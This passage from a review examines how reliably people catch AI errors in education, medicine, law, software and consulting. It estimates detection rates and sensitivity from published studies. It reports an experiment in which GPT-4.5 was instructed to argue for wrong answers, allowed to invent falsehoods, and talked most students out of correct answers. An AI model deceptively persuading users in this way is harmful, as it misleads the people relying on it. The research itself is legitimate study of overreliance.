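In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) avoided this ambiguity by recording students' answers before they talked to the AI. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong. On the last of the five, it always argued against the student's first answer.

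In one experiment, the last question each of 128 students answered was one they had been very unsure about, and the researchers never revealed the right answers. About 89% of students switched to the model's answer, and they switched no more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Their average confidence beforehand was only 23%, so most had little reason to keep their own answers.

A further experiment, with 420 students, made the assistant's error much easier to resist. The last question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always pushed the wrong answer. This table shows how many students gave up their right answer, with columns for whether the assistant had been right or wrong on the previous four questions.

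| Format | Right answers revealed after each question? | Assistant right so far | Assistant wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One-line message with no argument | No | 19% | 16% |
| One-line message with no argument | Yes | 25% | 6% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Students who never learned the right answers showed no sign of noticing that the assistant had been wrong four times in a row. Conversations changed 42% of answers overall, compared with 17% for one-line messages. A test that only shows people a wrong answer may therefore underestimate how often they would accept it after a conversation.

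GPT-4.5 was instructed to persuade and allowed to invent falsehoods. An ordinary chatbot that gets a date wrong hasn't been told to argue for it, so these figures may overstate what happens in normal use. On the other hand, few users are warned as directly as the students in the experiments with 128 and 420 participants, who had read that their advisor might be wrong and that they should think critically.

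Jones and colleagues also report figures from which we can estimate sensitivity. On the first question students discussed, before the assistant had a track record, students who were confident in their answer but faced disagreement from the assistant adopted its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. If we count keeping one's own answer as a flag, they flagged 43% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. On questions they were unsure about, students were no more likely to resist a wrong answer than a right one, so their d′ was close to zero.

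### Studying with a chatbot that makes mistakes

Learners are badly placed to catch errors because they don't yet know the material. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied 177 college students and adults learning introductory statistics on a site much like a commercial online course. Participants worked through practice problems and could at any time question a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors about the topic.

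Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) found that learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, even though the conditions favoured detection. Participants had an online textbook and could use search engines. Every chatbot answer had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers told participants to report any they noticed and paid a small bonus for doing so. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

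Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, so the true detection rate could be higher than 15%. The practice scores limit how much higher. If learners who noticed an error did as well as the error-free group, about 63%, and learners who missed it always got the problem wrong, an average score of 27.5% would mean that 44% had noticed. If some who missed the error solved the problem anyway, fewer had noticed. The true detection rate was therefore probably between 15% and 44%.

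That estimate assumes that the errors caused the whole gap in scores. The study was quasi-experimental, so the researchers had less control over who saw errors than they would in a randomised trial, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Judging how well learners told errors from correct answers also requires a false alarm rate alongside the 15%. If they reported 3% of the chatbot's correct answers, their d′ would be about 0.8, but if they reported 15%, it would be zero.

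Interviews and surveys helped explain why learners missed errors. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. This doesn't help a beginner who has no prior belief or a wrong one. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported more of its errors. Those with little experience of chatbots and those whose first language was not English reported fewer. Women and learners who knew less statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. These drops reflect the damage errors did, which can differ between groups that detect errors equally often.

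This result gives designers of study tools reason not to rely on a report button to find errors. When learners report few errors, the chatbot may be making few, or the learners may be missing most of them. Developers can find out which by adding a small number of known errors in a supervised trial and counting how many learners report.

### Students asked to judge finished answers

Engineering students did far better at catching errors when they were asked directly whether a solution was correct. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course. They judged whether each solution was correct and rated their confidence.

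The wrong solutions were real GPT-5.1 errors that the researchers replayed. They had run the model 100 times on each of 46 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests of basic physics concepts, then picked two questions on which it usually chose the same wrong option. A student who asks the model either question is therefore likely to get the same wrong answer.

Students rejected the wrong mechanics solution 94.7% of the time and the wrong electricity and magnetism solution 89.5% of the time. They also rejected the two right solutions, 10.5% and 31.6% of the time. Pooling the problems gives a detection rate of 92% and a false alarm rate of 21%, so the students were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones (d′ of about 2.2) and fairly ready to reject (response bias $c$ of about −0.3). By the paper's own counts, they were better at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right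 ones, although a statement in its results section says the opposite.

Its abstract also reports that students who used AI more often were worse at detecting errors, with a correlation of −0.36. That correlation uses the number of correct judgments on all four problems, so it counts rejections of right solutions as well as missed errors. Of the 22 misjudgments in the study, 16 were rejections of right solutions and 6 were missed errors. Heavier users may have rejected more right answers, which is nearly the opposite of what the abstract suggests. Supporting the abstract's claim would require correlating AI use with missed errors alone, and six are too few for that.

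Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, measured test scores and did not ask students to look for errors. Master's students on two courses took a multiple-choice test twice, and some saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations on one attempt. The computer vision test had eight questions with four options each, and students scored a point for every option they correctly marked true or false. GPT-4o got 27 of the 32 options right.

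Those scores allow a rough estimate of how often students overruled the model. Nine students took the test alone and averaged 30.3 points, then took it again with GPT-4o's answers and averaged 30.0. Copying the model would have given them 27, so on average they must have overruled it on at least three of the five options it got wrong. Another nine saw the model's answers on their first attempt and averaged 27.6. By the same reasoning, they overruled it on an average of at least about half an option out of five, though they may have overruled it as often as the first group and made more mistakes elsewhere.

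The groups were too small to establish that students resist a model's errors better after committing to their own answer, and the main statistical tests found no reliable effect of group or attempt. On the other course, in data visualisation, GPT-4o scored 18 out of 20, and the eleven students who saw its answers on the second attempt improved from 16.2 to 17.1. The same kind of help could plausibly raise or lower scores, depending on whether the model was more accurate than the class, and a change in scores doesn't measure how often students detected errors.

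### Health

Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 lay people in Britain descriptions of everyday medical situations and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, for example see a doctor or call an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The experiment measured how well participants did these tasks, not whether they could spot a chatbot's mistakes, although people often cite it as evidence that patients can't.

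Given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

The gap of 60 percentage points between 94.9% and 34.5% doesn't mean that people missed 60% of the models' errors. A person may have left out an important symptom, so that the model gave reasonable advice about the wrong problem. Or they may have chosen the wrong condition from a list that included the right one. The models named a relevant condition in most conversations, and someone who then left it out of their answer failed to use correct advice, which is closer to underreliance than to missing an error. A warning that made these users more suspicious could have made their answers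 worse.

A researcher can calculate detection rates from such conversations by recording whether the model's advice was right for the situation and whether the user's final answer followed it. The detection rate is the share of conversations with wrong advice in which the user did not follow it, and the false alarm rate is the same share for conversations with right advice. A user who departs from wrong advice may have misread it rather than noticed the error, so the researcher should also ask why the user did so.

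### Which comparisons between domains hold up

This table sets out the figures that look most like detection rates, with what the researchers counted as catching the error.

| Study | Material | What counts as catching an error | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Introductory statistics | Reporting it while studying | About 15% | – |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles | Not accepting the answer | About 20% | – |
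| Jones and colleagues, first question | Science, logic and facts | Keeping one's own answer | 43% | 16% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Basic physics | Answering "no" when asked if it is correct | 92% | 21% |

Differences in the participants and their tasks could explain why the fourth column shows people catching more errors in physics than in statistics. The statistics learners were new to the subject, had their own problems to solve and had to decide for themselves that an answer was worth reporting. The physics students knew the subject and judged four solutions, half of them wrong, with a yes-or-no question under each. Any of these differences could produce a large gap even if both groups had been studying the same subject.

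Experiments by Jones and colleagues show how much test conditions alone can change the result. When students were unsure of their answer and discussed it with the model, about 11% kept it. When they were confident and read only a one-line message from an assistant that had been wrong four times, 84% kept their right answer, or 94% if they had learned the right answers along the way. All the questions came from the same set of 30. Two studies of different domains could therefore differ by 70 points or more because of their test conditions alone.

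Comparisons within a study are sounder than comparisons across studies. Zhou and colleagues asked people the same thing about every domain, so their finding that people check anagrams and easy sums more reliably than city facts is good evidence about those tasks, at least with the errors models made in 2023. The comparison is soundest between questions of similar difficulty. Their sample questions about cities all score above 90 on the difficulty scale, while the sample sums range from 35 to 99, so an average for each domain would mix the effect of the subject with the effect of difficulty. The finding also doesn't show that people generally check arithmetic better than facts, because the safe zone for addition covered only easy sums.

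To learn whether its users miss more errors in health than in, say, personal finance, a team should give the same people answers from both domains. Both sets of answers should contain the same share of errors, and users should get the same instructions and the same way of flagging errors for each. The team should match the errors for how easily users could check them, or report checkable and uncheckable errors separately. It should then compare d′, because users may be more willing to flag any answer about their health, whether it is right or wrong.

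The number of errors tested matters as much as the number of people. In the physics study, students wrongly rejected 10.5% of the correct mechanics solutions and 31.6% of the correct solutions on electricity and magnetism. Each figure comes from a single problem, so the gap may reflect the particular problems rather than greater distrust of the model on electricity and magnetism. Suppose detection rates for individual errors typically vary by 20 percentage points around a domain's average. With two errors per domain, the difference between two domains would have a standard error of 20 points, however many people took part. With 20 errors per domain, it would be about 6 points, enough to identify a large difference but not a small one.

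## How often professionals catch errors in medicine, law, software and consulting

Professionals usually know more about their questions than the quiz writer knows about Australia, and they are responsible for the result. But a doctor or lawyer often consults a model because the answer isn't obvious. Randomised trials have measured how wrong advice affects doctors' diagnoses. There is a long public record of errors that lawyers missed, but it can't be used to calculate a detection rate. Experiments with programmers and consultants show some of the harm that errors do, but provide less evidence of how often people catch them.

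### Medicine

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's answers critically. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. Half the physicians, chosen at random, were offered the model's unmodified recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but important ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

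Three doctors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Under the scoring plan in the trial's pre-registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top diagnosis and sensible next steps.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
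|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained deliberate errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, their scores fell twice as much on the flawed cases as the averages show. Their reasoning score on those cases would then be about 57% to 62%, and the accuracy of their top diagnosis about 54% to 62%. So they probably still named the right diagnosis first in more than half of the cases with wrong advice.

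Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT at all, according to NEJM Clinician, so some of those who got a flawed case right may never have read the wrong advice. This result therefore isn't a detection rate. Separating automation bias from lack of knowledge would also require each physician to give a provisional diagnosis before seeing the advice.

A larger problem is that no group worked without advice. The comparison group received ordinary GPT-4o advice, which was presumably right most of the time. The 14-point gap therefore combines any harm from being misled by wrong recommendations with the loss of the help that right ones would have given.

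Another trial in Pakistan gives a rough idea of how much the lost help might matter. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources alone and 71.4% when they could also use a model. If the estimate above is right, Qazi and colleagues' physicians scored more than 42.6% even on the flawed cases, which, taken at face value, would mean that wrong advice was better than none.

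But the cases or the marking may have been easier in Qazi and colleagues' trial, where physicians with ordinary advice scored 84.9%, 13.5 points more than their counterparts in the other trial. Adding 13.5 points to the other trial's score without AI, 42.6%, gives about 56%. That is close to the estimated score with wrong advice, so the lost help could account for nearly the whole gap. The trial is good evidence that physicians did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but poor evidence that they did worse than they would have done alone.

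The other trial also found a good deal of underreliance. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so those physicians must have failed to get or accept some of its correct advice.

A better design would randomly give each physician right advice on two cases, wrong advice on two and no advice on two. With 44 physicians, that would yield 88 diagnoses in each condition, and comparing wrong advice with none would measure the harm directly. Errors in a third of the cases would still be far more common than they should be in a clinic, so physicians might miss a larger share of them in practice. Training doesn't remove the problem, since every physician in the trial had taken the course. In an experiment with mammograms, wrong AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral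 Nudges*, a further trial with 72 physicians, tested a traffic-light signal shown beside the advice.

### A live diagnostic assistant

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on errors the model itself made. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened. In 140 of the 260 consultations, chosen at random, the assistant displayed possible diagnoses as the doctor talked. In the other 120, its output was hidden from the doctor, so the researchers could measure how often doctors would have agreed with the assistant without its help.

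When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong and visible, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Not all of these matches can be attributed to overreliance, because doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 consultations (40%) when the suggestion was hidden. Misleading symptoms can lead a doctor and a model to the same wrong answer independently. After statistical adjustment, showing the suggestion raised agreement by 17 percentage points, which suggests overreliance but does not establish it, because the confidence interval ran from −3 to 37.

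The published counts also give the agreement rates for right suggestions.

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Doctor agreed when it was visible | Doctor agreed when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

Showing doctors a suggestion raised their agreement with it by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If we count a different first diagnosis as a rejection, doctors who saw the suggestions rejected 43% of the wrong ones and 18% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.7. Doctors who didn't see the suggestions gave first diagnoses that differed from 60% of the wrong ones and 36% of the right ones, a d′ of about 0.6. So seeing the suggestions seems to have made doctors more willing to agree without much changing how well their diagnoses separated right suggestions from wrong ones.

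The number of correct first diagnoses is a stronger sign of harm. Doctors who saw the suggestions were right in 79 consultations, and in 73 of those they agreed with a right suggestion. So they made at most 6 correct first diagnoses in the 51 consultations where the assistant was wrong. The same subtraction gives 14 of 47 when the wrong suggestion was hidden. This suggests that a wrong suggestion can lead a doctor away from a right diagnosis, but the comparison rests on 20 correct diagnoses by 13 doctors and needs a larger trial to confirm it.

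Doctors nonetheless did better overall with the assistant. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs both results, because a tool can cause some errors while preventing more. One researcher is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and doctors in the unassisted consultations could not look anything up. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the consultations took place in April and May 2025, so neither the benefit nor the error rate describes ordinary practice with a current model.

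### Law

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis, has kept a database of such incidents since 2025. It listed 1,455 incidents in mid-May 2026 and 2,334 by November 23 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

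These numbers don't measure how often lawyers catch a model's errors. The database covers cases where a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. It leaves out invented citations that lawyers deleted before filing and those that nobody noticed.

To calculate a detection rate, we would need to know how many errors lawyers received. For example, 600 invented citations would reach the courts if lawyers received 60,000 and caught 99% of them, or if they received 1,000 and caught 40%. Charlotin states in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings.

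The same difficulty affects trends. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If that is right, lawyers were receiving fewer invented cases, but the decline doesn't show whether they were checking more carefully. The counts for the most recent quarters are probably incomplete too. The database grew by 879 cases between mid-May and late November, but the quarterly figures suggest only about 700 new cases in that period. The rest were presumably older cases that Charlotin found late.

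Other research provides part of the missing denominator by measuring how often AI tools make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieved documents before answering. These rates don't show how lawyers handled the errors, and the tools have since changed.

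*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 invented references. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. Because the audit didn't depend on complaints to find invented references, it can show how many get past editors, but not how many the researchers themselves removed before submitting.

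A law firm could calculate its own detection rate by saving each AI draft, having someone check every citation in it, and comparing the draft with the filed version. The detection rate is the share of bad citations that the lawyers removed or corrected. The share of good citations they removed gives an upper limit on the false alarm rate, because lawyers also cut citations for space or strategy.

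### Why lawyers miss citations that are easy to check

An invented citation is one of the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look up whether a case exists in a minute or so. Two large law firms still filed a ten-page brief in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California dispute, in which about nine of 27 citations were wrong. At least two of the cited cases did not exist, Legal Newsline reports. Michael Wilner, the court-appointed special master, found the arguments persuasive enough to look up the cases, and only then discovered the problem.

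The ABA Journal reports that one of the lawyers had sent colleagues an outline without telling them that he had produced it partly with AI tools. It looked like a lawyer's own research, which normally involves reading the cases, so his colleagues may well have assumed that he had read them. They would not have seen a warning on the chatbot's screen. Firms can reduce this risk by keeping a visible label on AI-drafted text until a named person has checked it.

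Sometimes nobody checks even without such a handover. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026), a US appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 after finding that she had used AI to draft most or all of a brief and had not verified it. A court's warning doesn't guarantee better checking. Masnick (2026) describes lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them. They had reason to doubt the first brief, so their failure was in verification.

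Checking may also seem unrewarding when it turns up no errors. A lawyer can spend an afternoon looking up 50 citations and find nothing to correct, and this will happen more often as models improve. The radiologists who missed more cancers when cancers were rare were in a similar situation, but they still examined every image, while a lawyer may stop checking citations.

Looking up a citation can confirm only that the case exists. Hicks, who works for a non-profit that runs a free citation checker, points out that lawyers still have to read the case carefully to see whether it supports the argument, and check a database called a citator to see whether a later court overturned the decision. In research that Hicks cites, briefs by leading models sometimes conceded points to the other side unnecessarily. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch these concessions.

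In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a government lawyer's filing attributed fabricated quotations to real cases and misrepresented their holdings. Looking up the case names would not have exposed these errors, whether or not a model wrote them. The opposing party found the errors and told the court.

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that LawDistrict, a legal services company, analyzed 3,609 errors and classified 53% as invented cases, 26% as misdescriptions of real cases and 20% as false quotations. These percentages cover only errors that were detected. Misdescribed cases are harder to notice than invented ones, so they probably make up more than 26% of the errors that lawyers file. A firm that tests its checking only with invented citations will overestimate how well it catches errors.

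### Software

Programmers have checks that run even when nobody suspects an error. A compiler translates code into a form the computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. If a model writes code that calls a function that doesn't exist, many compilers won't build the program. An automated test then runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

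Neither check shows whether the program does what its user needs. Suppose a model writes a program to count small-boat arrivals in the first half of the year, but the program also counts those on July 1. Gemini made much the same mistake in its own calculation. The compiler accepts the code because the date comparison is valid, and a test using arrivals from March and October passes. To catch the error, a test must include an arrival on July 1, and its author must know that the date should be excluded.

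If the same model writes both the code and the test, it may repeat its misunderstanding in the test and expect the wrong total, so the test passes. Tests also tend to miss security holes, because they usually check that a program works when used as intended, while attackers look for inputs that nobody intended. Other faults appear only with far more data or users than the tests simulate.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), by Neil Perry and colleagues, 47 people solved security-related programming tasks, some with an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code overall but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The study doesn't give a detection rate for current tools, because the assistant was a very early one and the participants were writing code as well as reviewing it.

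In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well people and models found subtle bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT. Models trained to criticise code caught more of the bugs than human contractors paid to review it. The models also reported problems that weren't there, but people working with a model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

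Experienced developers reject much of the code that AI suggests in their ordinary work. In 2025, the research organisation METR observed 16 developers working on large open-source projects they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. This indicates that they had demanding standards, but without an independent check of each suggestion, we can't tell whether they rejected mainly faulty code or also a good deal of sound code that didn't match their style.

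A software team that wants to measure how well its reviewers catch errors should plant faults that pass its compiler and existing tests, since those are left for human reviewers to catch. It should pair each faulty change with a correct version and count the comments that object to correct code. It should also record each reviewer's verdict after reading the code and again after running it. If most of the faults they catch turn up only after they run the code, better tests will probably help more than telling reviewers to read carefully.

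### Consulting

In a 2023 experiment published as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after some training in prompting. They compared work that GPT-4 could do well with a task chosen because it would probably lead the model to a wrong answer. They called the boundary between the two a "jagged" frontier because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on different sides of it.

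The tasks within GPT-4's abilities, or "inside the frontier", were about a new shoe and ranged from inventing product ideas to writing marketing text. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced results that graders rated about 40% higher in quality.

For the task outside the frontier, consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet alone pointed to the wrong brand, and a careful reader of the interviews could see why. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with both GPT-4 and the training.

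Some consultants in this experiment worked without AI, and comparison with them shows that access to the model made professionals do worse on a task it handled badly than they would have done alone. Qazi and colleagues' trial leaves open whether this happens. If about 84% would have been right unaided, GPT-4 led at least one in six of those consultants to a wrong answer, or more than one in four with the training. The true numbers may be higher, because the model may also have helped some consultants who would otherwise have been wrong.

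The 70% and 60% are the shares of consultants who answered correctly, not the shares who caught an error. A consultant with GPT-4 could be right because she noticed its error, because she ignored its advice, or because it happened to lead her to the right answer. To separate these explanations, a study would have to save the conversations and count only the consultants to whom GPT-4 gave the wrong recommendation. The lower score after training could be partly chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a short course on prompting helps people spot a model's mistakes. Such training may even encourage people to use a model where it fails. Current models would probably solve this case, so a new version of the experiment would need a task beyond their abilities.

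A consultant's client may have little chance of noticing such an error. In the experiment, graders rated the recommendations written with AI as better argued, even when they were wrong. Outside readers can at least check the references in published reports. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) describes AI hallucinations in a report by one of the world's largest professional services firms. Readers can look up a false reference, but they have nothing so definite to check when a poor recommendation cites real sources.

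### How soon and how surely an error shows itself

Each field has some errors that reveal themselves almost at once and others that may never do so.

| Field | Likely to come to light quickly | May never come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A call to a function that doesn't exist | A security hole that nobody exploits |
| Law | An invented case in a contested filing | A weak argument that cites real cases |
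| Medicine | A drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy | A wrong diagnosis of an illness that clears up by itself |
| Consulting | A figure that contradicts the client's accounts | A recommendation to invest in the second-best brand |

Software has the fastest and most reliable checks, but only for errors that the compiler or tests cover. In court, an opponent has a strong motive to find false citations and usually reads the brief within weeks. Lawyers who use AI to draft a contract have no such opponent, and a bad clause may go unnoticed until the parties have a dispute years later. A doctor may discover a wrong diagnosis when the patient fails to improve, but some patients recover despite the wrong treatment or go to another doctor, so the first doctor may never learn of the mistake. A client who follows a consultant's advice rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise.

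These studies can't show whether professionals catch more errors in fields where errors become apparent sooner, because they counted different things: diagnostic scores, court decisions, inserted bugs and correct recommendations. *Lacey* shows that a quick and reliable check is of little use if nobody performs it. A compiler helps because it runs every time, whether or not the programmer has doubts. Law firms could get some of the same benefit from software, described by Hicks, that automatically looks up every citation before a brief is filed, though lawyers would still have to read the cases.

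A comparison of professions should use errors that are equally easy to expose, such as an invented legal case and a nonexistent software function, or a misread precedent and a misread requirement. It should also include who or what caught each error, and when. Otherwise, a bug that a customer reports six months later counts as "caught" in the same way as one that a test catches in seconds, before it can do harm.

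## How prior knowledge changes detection

People notice a confident error when it conflicts with something they already believe. If the quiz writer knows that Australia's parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, she will see that the chatbot's answer of 1913 is wrong. Even if she doesn't know the right year, related knowledge can give her reason to doubt the answer, such as remembering from school that parliament still met in Melbourne during the First World War. If she knows nothing about the move, she has no reason to doubt it. If she already believes parliament moved in 1913, perhaps because she once saw that year on a plaque about the city's founding, the answer will seem to confirm her belief.

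| Her belief beforehand | Chatbot says 1913 (wrong) | Chatbot says 1927 (right) |
|---|---|---|
| It was 1927 | Doubts the answer, rightly | Accepts the answer |
| No belief | Has no reason to doubt it | Has no reason to doubt it |
| It was 1913 | Accepts the answer and feels surer | Doubts the answer, wrongly |

People who know the right date will have high sensitivity (d′) on this question, and people with no belief about the date will have a d′ near zero. People who share the chatbot's misconception will have a negative d′, because they flag the right answer as an error more often than the wrong one. Averaging the three groups together hides these differences.

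In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Orson Xu says experts can compare an AI's explanation with what they know, while for less experienced users the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces them. He led a study of AI advice on skin conditions with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians, reported in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) and later in *Nature Medicine*. With a language model's explanations, lay people's diagnostic accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

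### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known comparison of users by experience. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

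| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal, reports that the very experienced radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average. When given wrong advice, they scored 26 percentage points higher than the inexperienced group, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point gap between the inexperienced and moderately experienced groups could easily be due to chance. However, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than moderately experienced ones to follow suggestions that rated a mammogram as too suspicious.

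As in Qazi and colleagues' trial with physicians, nobody worked without advice, so the falls in accuracy don't measure the harm of wrong advice alone. A simple model gives a rough idea of what experience contributed. Suppose radiologists adopt the suggestion in a share $a$ of cases, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise use their own judgment, which is right in a share $s$ of cases. Their accuracy is then

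$$\text{with right advice: } a+(1-a)s \qquad\qquad \text{with wrong advice: } (1-a)s$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $a$. By this estimate, inexperienced radiologists adopted 60% of suggestions and would have been right 49% of the time on their own. Very experienced radiologists adopted 37% and would have been right 72% of the time. So experience may have helped both by making radiologists less inclined to copy the suggestion and by making their own judgment more accurate.

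This model reproduces every figure in the table, even though its radiologists detect no errors and adopt wrong suggestions as often as right ones. Dratsch and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that experience limits the damage from wrong advice, but they don't establish that experienced radiologists recognised which suggestions were wrong. José Daniel Sánchez (not the Sánchez who tested models on financial documents) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, that the study's error rate was far higher than in systems doctors actually use and that the ratings had no consequences for patients.

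A smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine doctors read the same 20 scans both ways. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23% when they saw the mark. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. All three groups did about equally well on these scans without AI, so the inexperienced readers were not simply worse at reading them. They may have been less sure of their judgment, or less able to explain why the AI had marked a harmless feature. These percentages are based on only 30 readings per group in each condition.

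### Doctors in training

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring whether doctors notice errors. Twenty radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. About half the estimates were wrong. The residents recommended a next step, such as a biopsy, and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

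The ten residents in their first three years recommended the right step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. The ten in their fourth or fifth year, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

This may be because advanced residents could tell the right estimates from the wrong ones. They gave the right ones a median confidence rating of 5 and the wrong ones a median of 1. Early-stage residents gave medians of 4 and 3. They seem to have been somewhat suspicious of the wrong estimates, but not enough to keep the errors from affecting their decisions.

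With ten people in each group, one or two unusual residents could change the results noticeably. The advanced residents were also more senior, so the study can't separate knowledge of breast imaging from other experience. Its conditions made errors easy to notice. The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, the reports described the findings in words, and residents had to consider in every case whether to believe the AI. Advanced residents would probably catch fewer errors in a busy clinic.

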